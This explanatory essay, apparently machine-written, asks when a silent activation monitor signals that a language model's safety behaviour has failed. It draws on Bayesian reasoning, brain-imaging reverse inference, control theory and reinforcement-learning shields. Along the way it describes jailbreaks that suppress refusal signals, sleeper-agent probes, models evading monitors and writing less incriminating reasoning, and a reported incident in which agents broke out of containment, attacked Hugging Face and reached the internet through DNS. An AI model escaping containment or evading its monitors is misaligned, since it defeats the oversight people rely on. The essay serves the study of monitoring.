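# Whether a quiet internal monitor means that a learned system's safety function has failed

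## What a quiet monitor is and what it is meant to protect

A language model computes its answers in many layers, which produce numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called an activation monitor, to give a warning when the activations match a pattern associated with danger. Companies now attach these monitors to chatbots and coding agents to detect, for example, requests for malware. Most discussion of the monitors concerns how many dangerous cases they catch. A different problem arises when a monitor that used to give warnings stops giving them.

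Suppose a company has a monitor for harmful requests and a test set of several hundred prompts it knows are harmful. The monitor fires on nearly all of them. The company then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new examples) but leaves the monitor as it was. When it runs the test set again, the monitor hardly fires. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured a milder version of this on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan trained the monitors, froze them, altered the models in twelve ways and scored the monitors again on the same held-out prompts. At a setting that allows false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts that the harmful-request monitors caught fell by a median of ten percentage points. New monitors trained on the altered models recovered most of the lost accuracy.

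Such a drop in the monitors' readings does not show whether the altered models still refused harmful requests. An engineer who concludes from it that the update damaged the model's safety training may be right, but the question is how far lower readings are evidence of less safe behaviour. Here, a false positive means inferring from a quiet reading that safety has failed when it has not. Much of the technical literature instead uses the term for a false alarm, in which a monitor fires on a harmless input.

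### Four meanings of "monitor"

Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "monitor" loosely for four different things. A building with a fire alarm and sprinklers illustrates them. A smoke sensor sits in the ceiling, and a lamp at the front desk lights up when the sensor detects smoke. The sprinklers open when heat breaks a glass bulb. The owner wants all this equipment so that a fire goes out. The lamp can burn out while the sensor still works, and the sensor can fail while the sprinklers still open, so the lamp can stay dark during a fire that the sprinklers put out.

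In a language model, the smoke sensor corresponds to a component whose activity rises when a request is harmful. The term "monitor" strictly refers to this component, or to a classifier attached to the model for the same purpose. The lamp corresponds to the readout, the measurement that shows an observer the component's activity. The sprinkler corresponds to a control component, whose activity changes what the system does when there is danger, for instance by making a refusal more likely. The safety function is what the system must do in dangerous situations, such as not carrying out a harmful request, and an observer judges it only by the system's outward behaviour.

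Sensing and control can be separate inside a real model. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) suppress the refusal signal, while the harm signal often stays high. When it does, the monitor is active even though the model answers.

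Safety engineers made similar distinctions before language models were in wide use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems that contain machine learning. Their monitor architecture has guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and it treats recovery actions separately. The safety requirements of the whole system have their own template. The templates also distinguish two kinds of objection to a safety claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. A monitor that has gone quiet on known dangerous cases clearly undercuts any safety claim that rested on the monitor, but it is harder to settle whether it also rebuts the claim.

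### How an observer reads a model's internals

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Each layer reads a shared running list, the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. In the two models that Duan used, this list has between 2,000 and 4,000 entries per token.

The most common readout is a linear probe. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline method: take a set of labelled examples, record the activations at one layer, and fit a logistic regression. The fit yields a weight for each activation, written together as w, and a constant b. For a new prompt with activations h, the score is

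s = w·h + b

The probe computes a score s = w·h + b, where w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, and fires if s exceeds a threshold. With activations h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1, the score is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, so a probe with a threshold of 1 fires. If an update to the model lowers the first activation from 2 to 1, the score drops to 0.5 and the probe is quiet, even though the probe's weights and threshold are the same. One cannot tell from this calculation why h changed.

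A prompt has many tokens, so the designer must also choose which ones the probe reads. Duan used the last token of the prompt. One of the probes Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog averages the activations over all tokens. A probe that reads only one position can be quiet when the relevant signal is at another.

Some probes need very little training data. Anthropic built one for a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, in this case by writing vulnerable code. Anthropic computed the probe from the difference in activations between two short dialogues in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The probe performed well on the sleeper agent, but Anthropic left open whether the method would work on a model that had become deceptive without being deliberately trained to deceive.

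Three numbers describe how well a probe performs. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs on which it fires, and recall is the share of dangerous ones. Both depend on the threshold. Karne, for example, set every threshold so that the monitor fired on 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts. AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe can have a high AUC and still be quiet on most dangerous inputs. On 647 harmful requests in indirect wording, Karne's linear probe had an AUC of 0.91 but fired on only 43%.

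"Quiet" can therefore mean either that the reading is near the level seen on harmless inputs or that it is below the alarm threshold. Karne also measured a harm signal inside the model Gemma-4-31B-IT. On requests that the model went on to answer, the signal was 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above its level on harmless prompts. One monitor built on this signal had its alarm threshold at 2.1, so it would have been silent on a typical request of this kind even though the signal was present.

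Other readouts use features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and many features are active mainly for one recognisable concept. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a "misaligned persona" feature. According to OpenAI, this feature controls emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow when a model learns wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code.

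A reading alone shows only that some activity correlates with danger. To find out whether the activity has any effect, researchers remove the contribution of a component or direction (ablation), or add or subtract a direction (steering), and see how the output changes. Karne steered Qwen3Guard, a language model that labels requests as safe or unsafe, by adding the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect versions of the same requests. Of the indirect requests that the target model answers, the guard flagged 26% without steering and all of them with it, though the text was the same. When Karne removed the harm component from the added direction, half of the effect remained, which suggests that the guard's verdict depends partly on bluntness itself.

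### Readout and function in combination

A demand is a situation that requires the safety function, such as a fire or a harmful request. Without a demand, the readout should be quiet. When there is a demand, the readout can be active or quiet, and the function can work or fail. The table shows each combination for the building and for Karne's linear probe on the 647 indirectly worded requests. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

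| Readout | Safety function | A fire in the building | Requests in Karne's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Works | The lamp lights and the sprinklers put the fire out | Flagged and refused: 206 |
| Active | Fails | The lamp lights, but someone has shut off the water | Flagged and answered: 71 |
| Quiet | Works | The lamp has burnt out, and the sprinklers put the fire out | Not flagged, refused: 101 |
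| Quiet | Fails | The lamp has burnt out and someone has shut off the water | Not flagged, answered: 269 |

All four combinations occurred many times, but the model answered about 73% of the requests on which the probe was quiet and only about 26% of those on which it fired. A quiet probe was therefore evidence of failure in this test.

The result has limits. Every request was harmful, whereas most traffic is harmless. Karne also counted a request as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts, which is a strict standard. The model was the same throughout, so the quiet readings came from soft wording, not from any loss of safety over time. When the same requests were worded bluntly, the probe was quiet on about 37 of them, and the model answered only 5 of those.

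### Activation monitors in use

Companies want these monitors largely because they cost little to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, notes that monitoring a language model with a second one of similar ability could double the cost of serving the first. A probe reuses activations that the model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes a cascade in which classifiers that use little compute screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. It also adds linear probes to the system. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), both companies have deployed cascades that begin with a probe.

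OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four layers of monitoring, with activation probes as "Layer 0". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the unflagged activity to the next layer, a reviewer based on a language model. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), it does this because it is still testing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. The sample guards against assuming that unflagged activity is safe, which is the opposite error to a false alarm.

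The same account includes a case in which monitors were silent because they were not running. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. The episode began during cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. In September containment failed when a model in training reached the internet through DNS queries (the lookups that turn site names into addresses), but this time the monitors were running and raised an alert within 15 minutes. The alert probably did not come from the activation probes, since NDTV Profit reports that frontier training runs skip the probe stage.

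*Telling FIBS* (2026) found that probes for sabotage did better than every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, and it recommends them for any deployment of potentially risky models. It adds that if a model behaves dangerously only when a malicious persona is active, a probe may detect nothing at other times. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) proposes real-time probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating on the task.

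Internal readings also appear in system cards, the documents in which developers report on a new model's safety. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists readings of emotion concepts that affect behaviour when researchers steer with them, and an automated pipeline that flags training transcripts.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It was also less likely to put incriminating information into its chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer. The drop in flags could therefore come from better behaviour or from reasoning that contains less evidence. Other OpenAI evaluations favour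 the first explanation, and OpenAI saw the model evade its monitors mainly when instructed to. These monitors read text, but a drop in how often a probe fires is ambiguous in the same way.

Judging the safety function itself requires looking at behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists fixed evaluations, observation in production, and AI agents that try to provoke misconduct. These measurements also have weaknesses, since a model may recognise a test and act differently in it. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so in that instance the tests understated how safe the models were in use.

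## How much a quiet reading says about failure

Before checking a monitor, an engineer usually has some idea of how likely it is that the system has failed. Bayes' theorem shows how much a quiet reading should change that estimate. The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that the system has failed divided by the probability that it works. A 5% chance of failure means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

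odds of failure after a quiet reading = prior odds × P(quiet given failed) / P(quiet given working)

The prior odds are the odds of failure before the reading. P(quiet given failed) is the share of failed systems that read quiet, and P(quiet given working) is the share of working systems that do. The likelihood ratio is the first share divided by the second. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of failure, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

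A quiet reading is strong evidence of failure only when working systems are rarely quiet. The likelihood ratio is the share of failed systems that are quiet divided by the share of working systems that are quiet. The first share cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the second. If 60% of working systems are quiet, the ratio is at most 1.67, even if every failed system is quiet.

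### A worked example

In this invented example, a company runs 1,000 systems, each with a control component, and 50 have lost their safety function. An observer reads each component once, at an arbitrary moment. The component is quiet in 90% of the failed systems and in 60% of the working ones, many of which have nothing dangerous to deal with at that moment.

In total, 615 systems give a quiet reading, of which 45 (7.3%) have failed and 570 are working. A quiet reading is 1.5 times as likely from a failed system as from a working one (0.9/0.6), so it raises the estimated probability of failure only from 5% to 7.3%.

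Now suppose the observer takes readings only during demands, for instance by sending each system a request it should refuse. The working components have something to react to, and only 10% of them stay quiet. The failed systems give the same readings as before. Of the 140 systems with a quiet reading, 95 are working and 45, or 32%, have failed. The ratio has risen from 1.5 to 9.

This is much better evidence, but concluding that a system has failed would still be wrong about two times in three, because working systems outnumber failed ones by 19 to 1. Failure would be the more likely explanation only if the ratio exceeded 19. With 90% of failed systems quiet, fewer than about 4.7% of working systems would have to be quiet during a demand. The prior matters just as much. If half of the company's systems had failed, a ratio of 9 would put the probability of failure at 90%.

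In Karne's test of indirectly worded harmful requests, the linear probe was quiet on about 79% of the requests that the model answered and 33% of those it refused, a ratio of 2.4. These figures come from approximate counts, and each case is a single request rather than a whole system. A quiet probe raised the probability of an answer from about 53% to 73%. If the model had answered only 5% of the requests, the same ratio would have raised the probability from 5% to about 11%.

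### Control components and alarms

The invented company's components help to produce safe behaviour, so if one is quiet during a demand, that is evidence that the safety function has failed, just as a closed sprinkler is in a burning room.

By contrast, a quiet reading from an alarm for harmful conduct is evidence against failure. A probe for sabotage in a coding agent, for example, should fire often on an unsafe agent and rarely on a safe one, so silence is more common among working systems. Suppose that such an alarm fires on 70% of the company's failed systems and 10% of its working ones. It is then quiet on 15 failed systems and 855 working ones, so a quiet reading lowers the probability of failure from 5% to 1.7%.

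| Invented case, 50 of 1,000 systems failed | Failed and quiet | Working and quiet | Likelihood ratio | Share of quiet systems that have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control component, read at any time | 45 | 570 | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| Control component, read only on demands | 45 | 95 | 9 | 32% |
| Alarm for harmful conduct | 15 | 855 | 0.33 | 1.7% |

An observer who does not know what a component does cannot tell whether its inactivity is a good or bad sign. A feature labelled "harm" might be active when a model recognises a harmful request and is about to refuse it, or when the model is writing something harmful. The "misaligned persona" feature that OpenAI found tends to be active when a model behaves badly, so its inactivity is mildly reassuring.

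A quiet reading from a monitor for harmful requests is harder to interpret. Activity in this monitor is a sign that a harmful request has arrived, but it doesn't show how the model will respond. If the monitor stays quiet on a request that the engineer knows is harmful, that is evidence of failure only to the extent that refusals correlate with the signal the monitor reads. A monitor that isn't running, like OpenAI's before the attack on Hugging Face, is quiet whether or not the safety function has failed, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

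### Reverse inference in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have faced an older form of this problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare research on the internals of neural networks with research on the brain and find that both fields have had trouble inferring what a whole system is doing from a reading of one component.

In a typical brain-imaging experiment, volunteers do a task that should engage a known mental process, such as reading, while a scanner records which brain regions become more active. Reverse inference means starting from the active region and concluding that the mental process took place. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack described an epidemic of such reasoning, including in his own papers. One of his examples is a study of people who could punish cheats in an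 economic game. Part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, became active when the punishment took effect. The researchers inferred that punishing was rewarding, because other studies had linked the striatum to reward.

This is affirming the consequent, which means inferring X from "if X, then Z" and Z. The inference is invalid because something other than X may also produce Z. Poldrack treated activity in the region as evidence and used Bayes' theorem to work out its strength. That strength depends mostly on selectivity, or how much more often the region is active when the process is engaged than when it is not. If many mental processes activate a region, its activity is weak evidence for any one of them.

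Poldrack measured how strongly activity in Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, indicates that a task involves language. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activity inside a cube 20 mm wide. The region was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8.5%). The ratio of these two rates is 2.3, so seeing the region active should raise a 50% estimate that a task involves language to 69%. By a common convention, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence. Smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with a ratio of 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide.

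### Defences of the inference

Many readers thought Poldrack had shown that reverse inference is a fallacy, and the phrase "reverse inference fallacy" began to appear in peer reviews. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, replied that activity can support conclusions about mental processes. He proposed calculating the probabilities within a single task, where a region may be far more selective than it is across all tasks. Poldrack (2013) responded in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* when Hutzler's paper first appeared online. He did not dispute the analysis, and he pointed out that he had never called the inference wholly fallacious. He objected that researchers hardly ever use it within a task they already have data on, and instead use it where they do not know what to expect.

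*Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, by Calzavarini and Cevolani, surveys other ways to repair the inference. Some researchers would look at networks of brain regions instead of single regions, or train classifiers on patterns of activity, much as engineers train probes on a language model. The philosopher Edouard Machery would leave out each hypothesis's prior probability and report only how well the hypothesis predicts the activity. That avoids a difficult estimate, but anyone deciding whether a system has failed still needs it.

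Measuring selectivity takes data from many studies. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* explains that the activity in a single study results from its task, so a conclusion about mental processes may only describe that task. Its analysis pools many studies, and NeuroSynth, a website built for the same purpose, covers more than 14,000.

Even with that much data, researchers disagree about how to interpret the results. In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used NeuroSynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which many kinds of task activate, is selective for pain. Yarkoni, who created NeuroSynth, objected in *Still not selective* that they had misunderstood the statistics and had defined selectivity in a way that could not support the claim. According to Calzavarini and Cevolani, he objected that the pair had compared z-scores, which measure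 how sure one can be that an association exists, instead of the probabilities of each process given the activity. An engineer with a large test set can make the same mistake. Over 10,000 prompts, a small drop in a probe's readings may be highly statistically significant and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Base rates were another problem. Pain comes up in 3.5% of the imaging studies and memory in 16%, but NeuroSynth uses a prior of 50% for every term. Poldrack's ratio of 2.3 raises a prior of 50% to 69%, but a prior of 3.5% to only about 8%.

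Researchers still disagree about reverse inference. According to UC Irvine's talk announcement, *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* (2025), the philosopher Adina Roskies considers it "overly maligned" and thinks the usual step from process to region has deeper problems than neuroscientists recognise. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, finds the newer classifiers impressive but urges caution about what people conclude from them. Calzavarini and Cevolani suggest separating a strong form of the inference, which is a reason to accept a conclusion, from a weak form, which only picks out a hypothesis worth testing. A quiet monitor with a ratio of 1.5 is good enough for the weak use, so it is a reason to test the system's behaviour.

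### What changes when the region is inactive

Poldrack and his critics were arguing about what can be inferred from activity, and the logic is different for inactivity. The argument "If the process is engaged, the region is active; the region is inactive; therefore the process is not engaged" is valid. Similarly, if a component is always active during a demand when the safety function works, then seeing it quiet during a demand means that the function has failed.

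Inactivity would rule out a process only if the region were always active during that process, which is seldom strictly true. In Poldrack's data, the region in Broca's area was inactive in 81% of the comparisons that involved language and in 92% of those that did not. The likelihood ratio for inactivity is about 0.88, so someone who started with a 50% estimate that language was involved should lower it only to 47%. Activity in the same region would have raised it to 69%.

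A component's activity is good evidence that a process is under way only if the component is rarely active without it, while silence is good evidence that the process is absent only if the component is rarely quiet during it. Poldrack's introduction to Bayes' theorem uses the example of rain and clouds, with rain on 20% of days, clouds on 30%, and no rain without clouds. A cloudy sky then puts the chance of rain at 67%, but a clear sky rules it out. Broca's area is the reverse case, since its activity is some evidence of language processing but its silence is very little evidence against it. Choosing a smaller region probably makes silence even weaker evidence, because fewer activations fall inside it and it will be inactive in more of the studies that involve language processing.

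Researchers have directly measured how often a working function produces a quiet readout in patients with brain injuries. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* covers 353 adults at six centres. The researchers gave them commands while recording their brain activity with functional MRI, EEG (electrodes on the scalp), or both. Of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands at the bedside, 43 showed a response in the recordings. The other 69 (62%) could follow commands but had a quiet readout.

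This 62% is close to the 60% in the invented example, and it limits what a quiet recording can show. If 62% of all patients who can follow commands have quiet recordings, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1.6, even if every patient without the ability had a quiet recording. Of the 241 patients who gave no visible response, 60 responded in the recordings, so a doctor who relied on bedside behaviour alone would have missed them. Of those 60 patients, 36 had both tests, compared with only 34% of all participants, so a second readout may well pick up responses that one readout misses.

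False positives need measuring too. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* ran published EEG analyses on recordings of patients who had received no study command, to see how often each analysis would still report a response. Without that rate, a doctor cannot tell how strongly an active reading indicates that a patient followed a command.

Engineers who work on language models have an advantage over neuroscientists here, because a safety function is outward behaviour, while a mental process is hidden. An engineer can send a model thousands of harmful requests and count how often the readout was quiet when the model refused and when it didn't. The ratio of those two rates holds for the model and the kind of request tested. After an update, the share of working systems that give a quiet reading may be very different, and an engineer who still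 uses the old figure is drawing the inference without data to support it, which is what Poldrack objected to.

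## Silence because nothing needs correcting

A working system's monitor can be quiet because the system's control is good. A thermostat that holds a room at 20°C leaves almost no temperature error, whatever the weather. The error looks the same on a mild day, when no heating is needed, as on a freezing day, when the heating runs at full power.

### Error and output

Let x be the error, meaning how far some quantity has moved from its target. A disturbance d pushes the quantity away from the target, and a controller pushes back by an amount u, its output:

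x = d + u

The controller measures the error and pushes against it in proportion. A constant k, the gain, sets how hard it pushes:

u = −kx

Putting the second equation into the first gives x = d − kx, and therefore

x = d / (1 + k) and u = −kd / (1 + k)

With a disturbance of 10 and a gain of 99, the error is 0.1 and the output is −9.9. Without the controller, the error would be 10. The controller has removed 99% of the error that an observer could have used to detect the disturbance. An alarm that goes off at an error of 1 stays silent, while a readout of the output shows a value almost as large in magnitude as the disturbance.

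| Situation | Error x | Output u |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance of 10, controller works | 0.1 | −9.9 |
| Disturbance of 10, controller disconnected | 10 | 0 |
| No disturbance, controller works | 0 | 0 |
| No disturbance, controller disconnected | 0 | 0 |

The error therefore behaves like an alarm for harmful conduct, so its silence is a good sign. The output is more like a control component, and its silence is a bad sign when the safety function is needed. In a language model, a feature that is active when the model starts to comply with a harmful request would resemble the error, and one that pushes the model towards refusing would resemble the output.

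This kind of controller can never bring the error all the way to zero, because with no error there would be no output, and the disturbance would push the quantity away again. Integral control solves the problem by making the output change at a rate proportional to the error:

du/dt = −kx

The output keeps changing as long as any error remains and holds its value once the error is gone. Under a constant disturbance d, the system can only come to rest when the error x is 0 and the output u is −d. If a disturbance of 10 arrives suddenly, the error after t seconds is 10e^(−kt), where k is the gain. With a gain of 100 per second, the error drops below 0.1 in about 0.05 seconds and continues towards zero, while the output settles at −10. An observer who checks the error once a second will probably miss both the disturbance and its correction.

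### Causation without correlation

Many statistical methods for finding causes in observational data assume that if one variable affects another, the two will correlate, unless the structure of the causal network rules this out. Statisticians call this assumption Faithfulness and defend it by arguing that two causal effects could cancel exactly only through an unlikely coincidence. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, replies that a control system produces this cancellation systematically, because its purpose is to hold a variable constant against disturbances. The correlations remain absent when the system's parameters change, and collecting more data does not reveal them.

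Kennaway simulated an integral controller with a gain of 100 for 1,000 seconds, with a disturbance that varied smoothly and at random. The controller's output and the disturbance both act directly on the controlled quantity, but their correlations with it were 0.002 and 0.043 respectively. Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 in these simulations as indistinguishable from zero. The output and the disturbance, which have no direct causal link, had a correlation of −0.999.

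In another simulation, the target varied as well. The output then had a correlation of about 0.7 with both the controlled quantity and the target, and about −0.7 with the disturbance. Its correlation with the error was −0.002, although the output responds directly only to the error. A researcher who used correlations to look for the controller's input would have wrongly ruled out the error.

Economists tell a story about the same mistake and credit the idea to Milton Friedman. A house has a good thermostat, so the furnace burns more oil in cold weather and the indoor temperature stays the same. One econometrician studies the records and finds that burning oil has no effect on the indoor temperature and seems to make the weather colder. Another decides that cold weather makes the furnace burn oil, but agrees that neither the oil nor the weather affects the indoor temperature, so the two of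 them switch off the furnace to save money.

The blog post *A hand on the thermostat* applies the story to central banks. The Bank of Canada tries to keep inflation at 2%. If it does this well, a graph of inflation against unemployment or any other variable will be flat, and any bumps will reflect only the bank's errors. The post suggests studying a period when policymakers were not trying to control inflation. For a neural network, the equivalent would be to disable the control component and see what happens.

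Kennaway agrees that experiments can recover causal links that correlations hide, but adds that their results can look odd, because sometimes the sign of a causal connection is that nothing happens. If someone opens a window in January and the room stays at 20°C, the heating is most likely making up the difference.

A language model that refuses a harmful request may not contain a feedback loop of this kind. Kennaway showed that strong control can exist alongside a silent error signal, but whether it does in a particular model has to be tested by experiments on that model.

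### Shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An untrained agent will try dangerous actions because it has no other way to learn where they lead. A shield is a separate program that blocks or replaces such actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before training begins, using a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check each action the agent chooses and replace the unsafe ones.

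Shields often act well before an accident would occur. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An overflow alarm on this tank would never go off, even if the agent tried to open the valve at every step.

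The number of actions that the shield replaces is more informative than the alarm because it measures the controller's output. This number may fall during training because the agent has learned to choose safe actions. Whether the agent learns this depends partly on the reward it receives when the shield overrules it. Suppose a robot facing a wall chooses to move forward, and the shield makes it turn left instead, which earns a point. If the designer penalises the choice to move forward, the robot has a reason to stop making it. If the designer instead credits the point to the forward move, driving at walls seems as good as turning left, so the robot may keep doing it indefinitely while the shield keeps correcting it.

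The robot never hits the wall under either scheme, but Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that both require the shield to stay on after training. If the agent gets credit for the shield's replacement action, its final policy is likely to include unsafe choices. A penalty makes unsafe choices less attractive but does not guarantee that the agent will abandon all of them. An agent that only ever chooses from a list of safe actions gets no feedback about the unsafe ones.

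### What happens without the shield

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested what agents had learned by removing their shields. They used six grid tasks in which the agent has incomplete information about its situation, such as escaping from a faster robot or crossing a maze of traps. In some runs they switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes. In others they gradually lowered the probability of applying it from 1 to 0, so that the agent increasingly faced the consequences of its unsafe choices. The table gives the number of safety violations for one learning algorithm over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks. Each episode can contain at most one violation.

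| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agents had perfect safety records while the shield was fully on, but these records did not show how they would behave without it. When the shield was suddenly removed, they committed about half as many violations as agents that had never had one, so they had learned something about safety, but far less than their records suggested. Removing the shield gradually worked much better, although it did not eliminate violations.

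*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports that most agents trained with a shield were less safe once it was removed than agents trained without one. The agents played a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a player loses by crashing into the other snake or into itself. The shield estimated the risk of a collision over the next several moves and blocked any move whose risk was too high. Some agents also lost 100 points for each blocked move, the same penalty as for losing the game.

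Könighofer and colleagues interrupted training every 10,000 steps and had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield. The agents that had trained without a shield generally crashed least. The penalties helped noticeably in one case, where a cautious agent trained with a very strict shield. They helped less with an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this may be because the penalty applied to moves that might lead to a crash later, which made it harder for the agent to connect the penalty with the crash.

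The final results for the aggressive agent show that a shield can hide large differences between policies. With a strict shield on, all four versions of the agent won between 906 and 925 of 1,000 games, and none lost through a collision. With the shield off, the version trained without a shield won 870, the version trained with a shield but no penalties won 698, and the two trained with penalties won 741 and 776.

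The two studies disagree about whether an agent that suddenly loses its shield is safer than one that never had it, perhaps because their tasks differed. In Carr and colleagues' tasks, rewards were rare and many unshielded agents struggled to learn at all, so the shield gave shielded agents an early advantage. In Snake, unshielded agents crashed often early on and learned from it. In both studies, agents that had committed no violations under a shield committed some when they lost it.

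Shielding is still limited to fairly small problems. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library that connects shields to standard training software, which researchers previously had to do by hand. The user must still supply a model of the environment, except in a set of grid worlds for which the software writes one automatically. The software then computes the risk of every action in every state, which is practical only if there are not too many states. A chatbot has far too many possible conversations for this method to work.

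Pranger and Könighofer also compared agents with and without shields. In one grid world, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, so its reward was a poor guide to its safety. Shielded agents reached a high reward early and had few accidents. Some accidents were still possible because the shield allowed actions with a risk of up to 1% or 0.1%, depending on the run.

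### How training changes the remaining hazards

If a shield or monitor stays on and intervenes less and less, the system it watches may have become safer on its own without the combination of system and monitor becoming safer. A monitor catches some kinds of hazard better than others, and further training may eliminate mainly the kinds that the monitor already catches.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network controller drove the car. A separate safety monitor used a laser scanner to measure the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and braked if a collision was close. The monitor contained no machine learning and never changed. The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes,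 four levels of traffic and four random seeds.

Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the same drive and allowed the monitor to brake during the last two seconds before the crash. This showed which crashes it could prevent. They call the proportion of crashes prevented the monitor's coverage, so

crash rate with monitor = crash rate without monitor × (1 − coverage)

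The table gives the results in the lightest traffic. The column of prevented crashes is the crash rate without the monitor multiplied by the coverage.

| Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes prevented per km | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.72 | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.38 | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.46 | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.39 | 0.151 |
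| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.17 | 0.125 |

Prevented crashes fell by about three quarters between C1 and C5, and the car as a whole became safer. They also fell by more than half between C2 and C5, but the car became slightly less safe. This loss of safety was clearer with twice as many vehicles on the road. Without the monitor, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2, but when both had the monitor, C5 crashed 18% more often. The monitor also prevented fewer crashes, about 0.31 per kilometre with C5 compared with about 0.52 with C2.

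Terrosi and colleagues explain this by the kinds of mistake each controller made. C2 made many mistakes, but the monitor could correct most of them. C5 had learned to avoid many of the situations that led to those mistakes, and a larger share of its remaining mistakes were ones the monitor could not correct in time. An engineer who measured the coverage with C2 and assumed it still held for C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels, which is 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

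The study used one simulated car, which was still very unsafe at the end of its training, and the effect did not appear at every stage. The monitor in these tests could not cause accidents, whereas real emergency braking sometimes does when another car is following closely. Terrosi and colleagues offer the study as proof that the effect can occur, but they do not expect their numbers to apply to real vehicles. They recommend testing the controller and monitor together whenever the controller changes.

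When a monitor intervenes less often, feedback control suggests that the controller may have improved or that the monitor may have failed. A third possibility is that both work as before on the hazards they can handle, but the hazards have changed. An engineer can distinguish these cases by counting accidents in the complete system, if there are enough of them, but not by counting interventions.

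### Practice and brain activity

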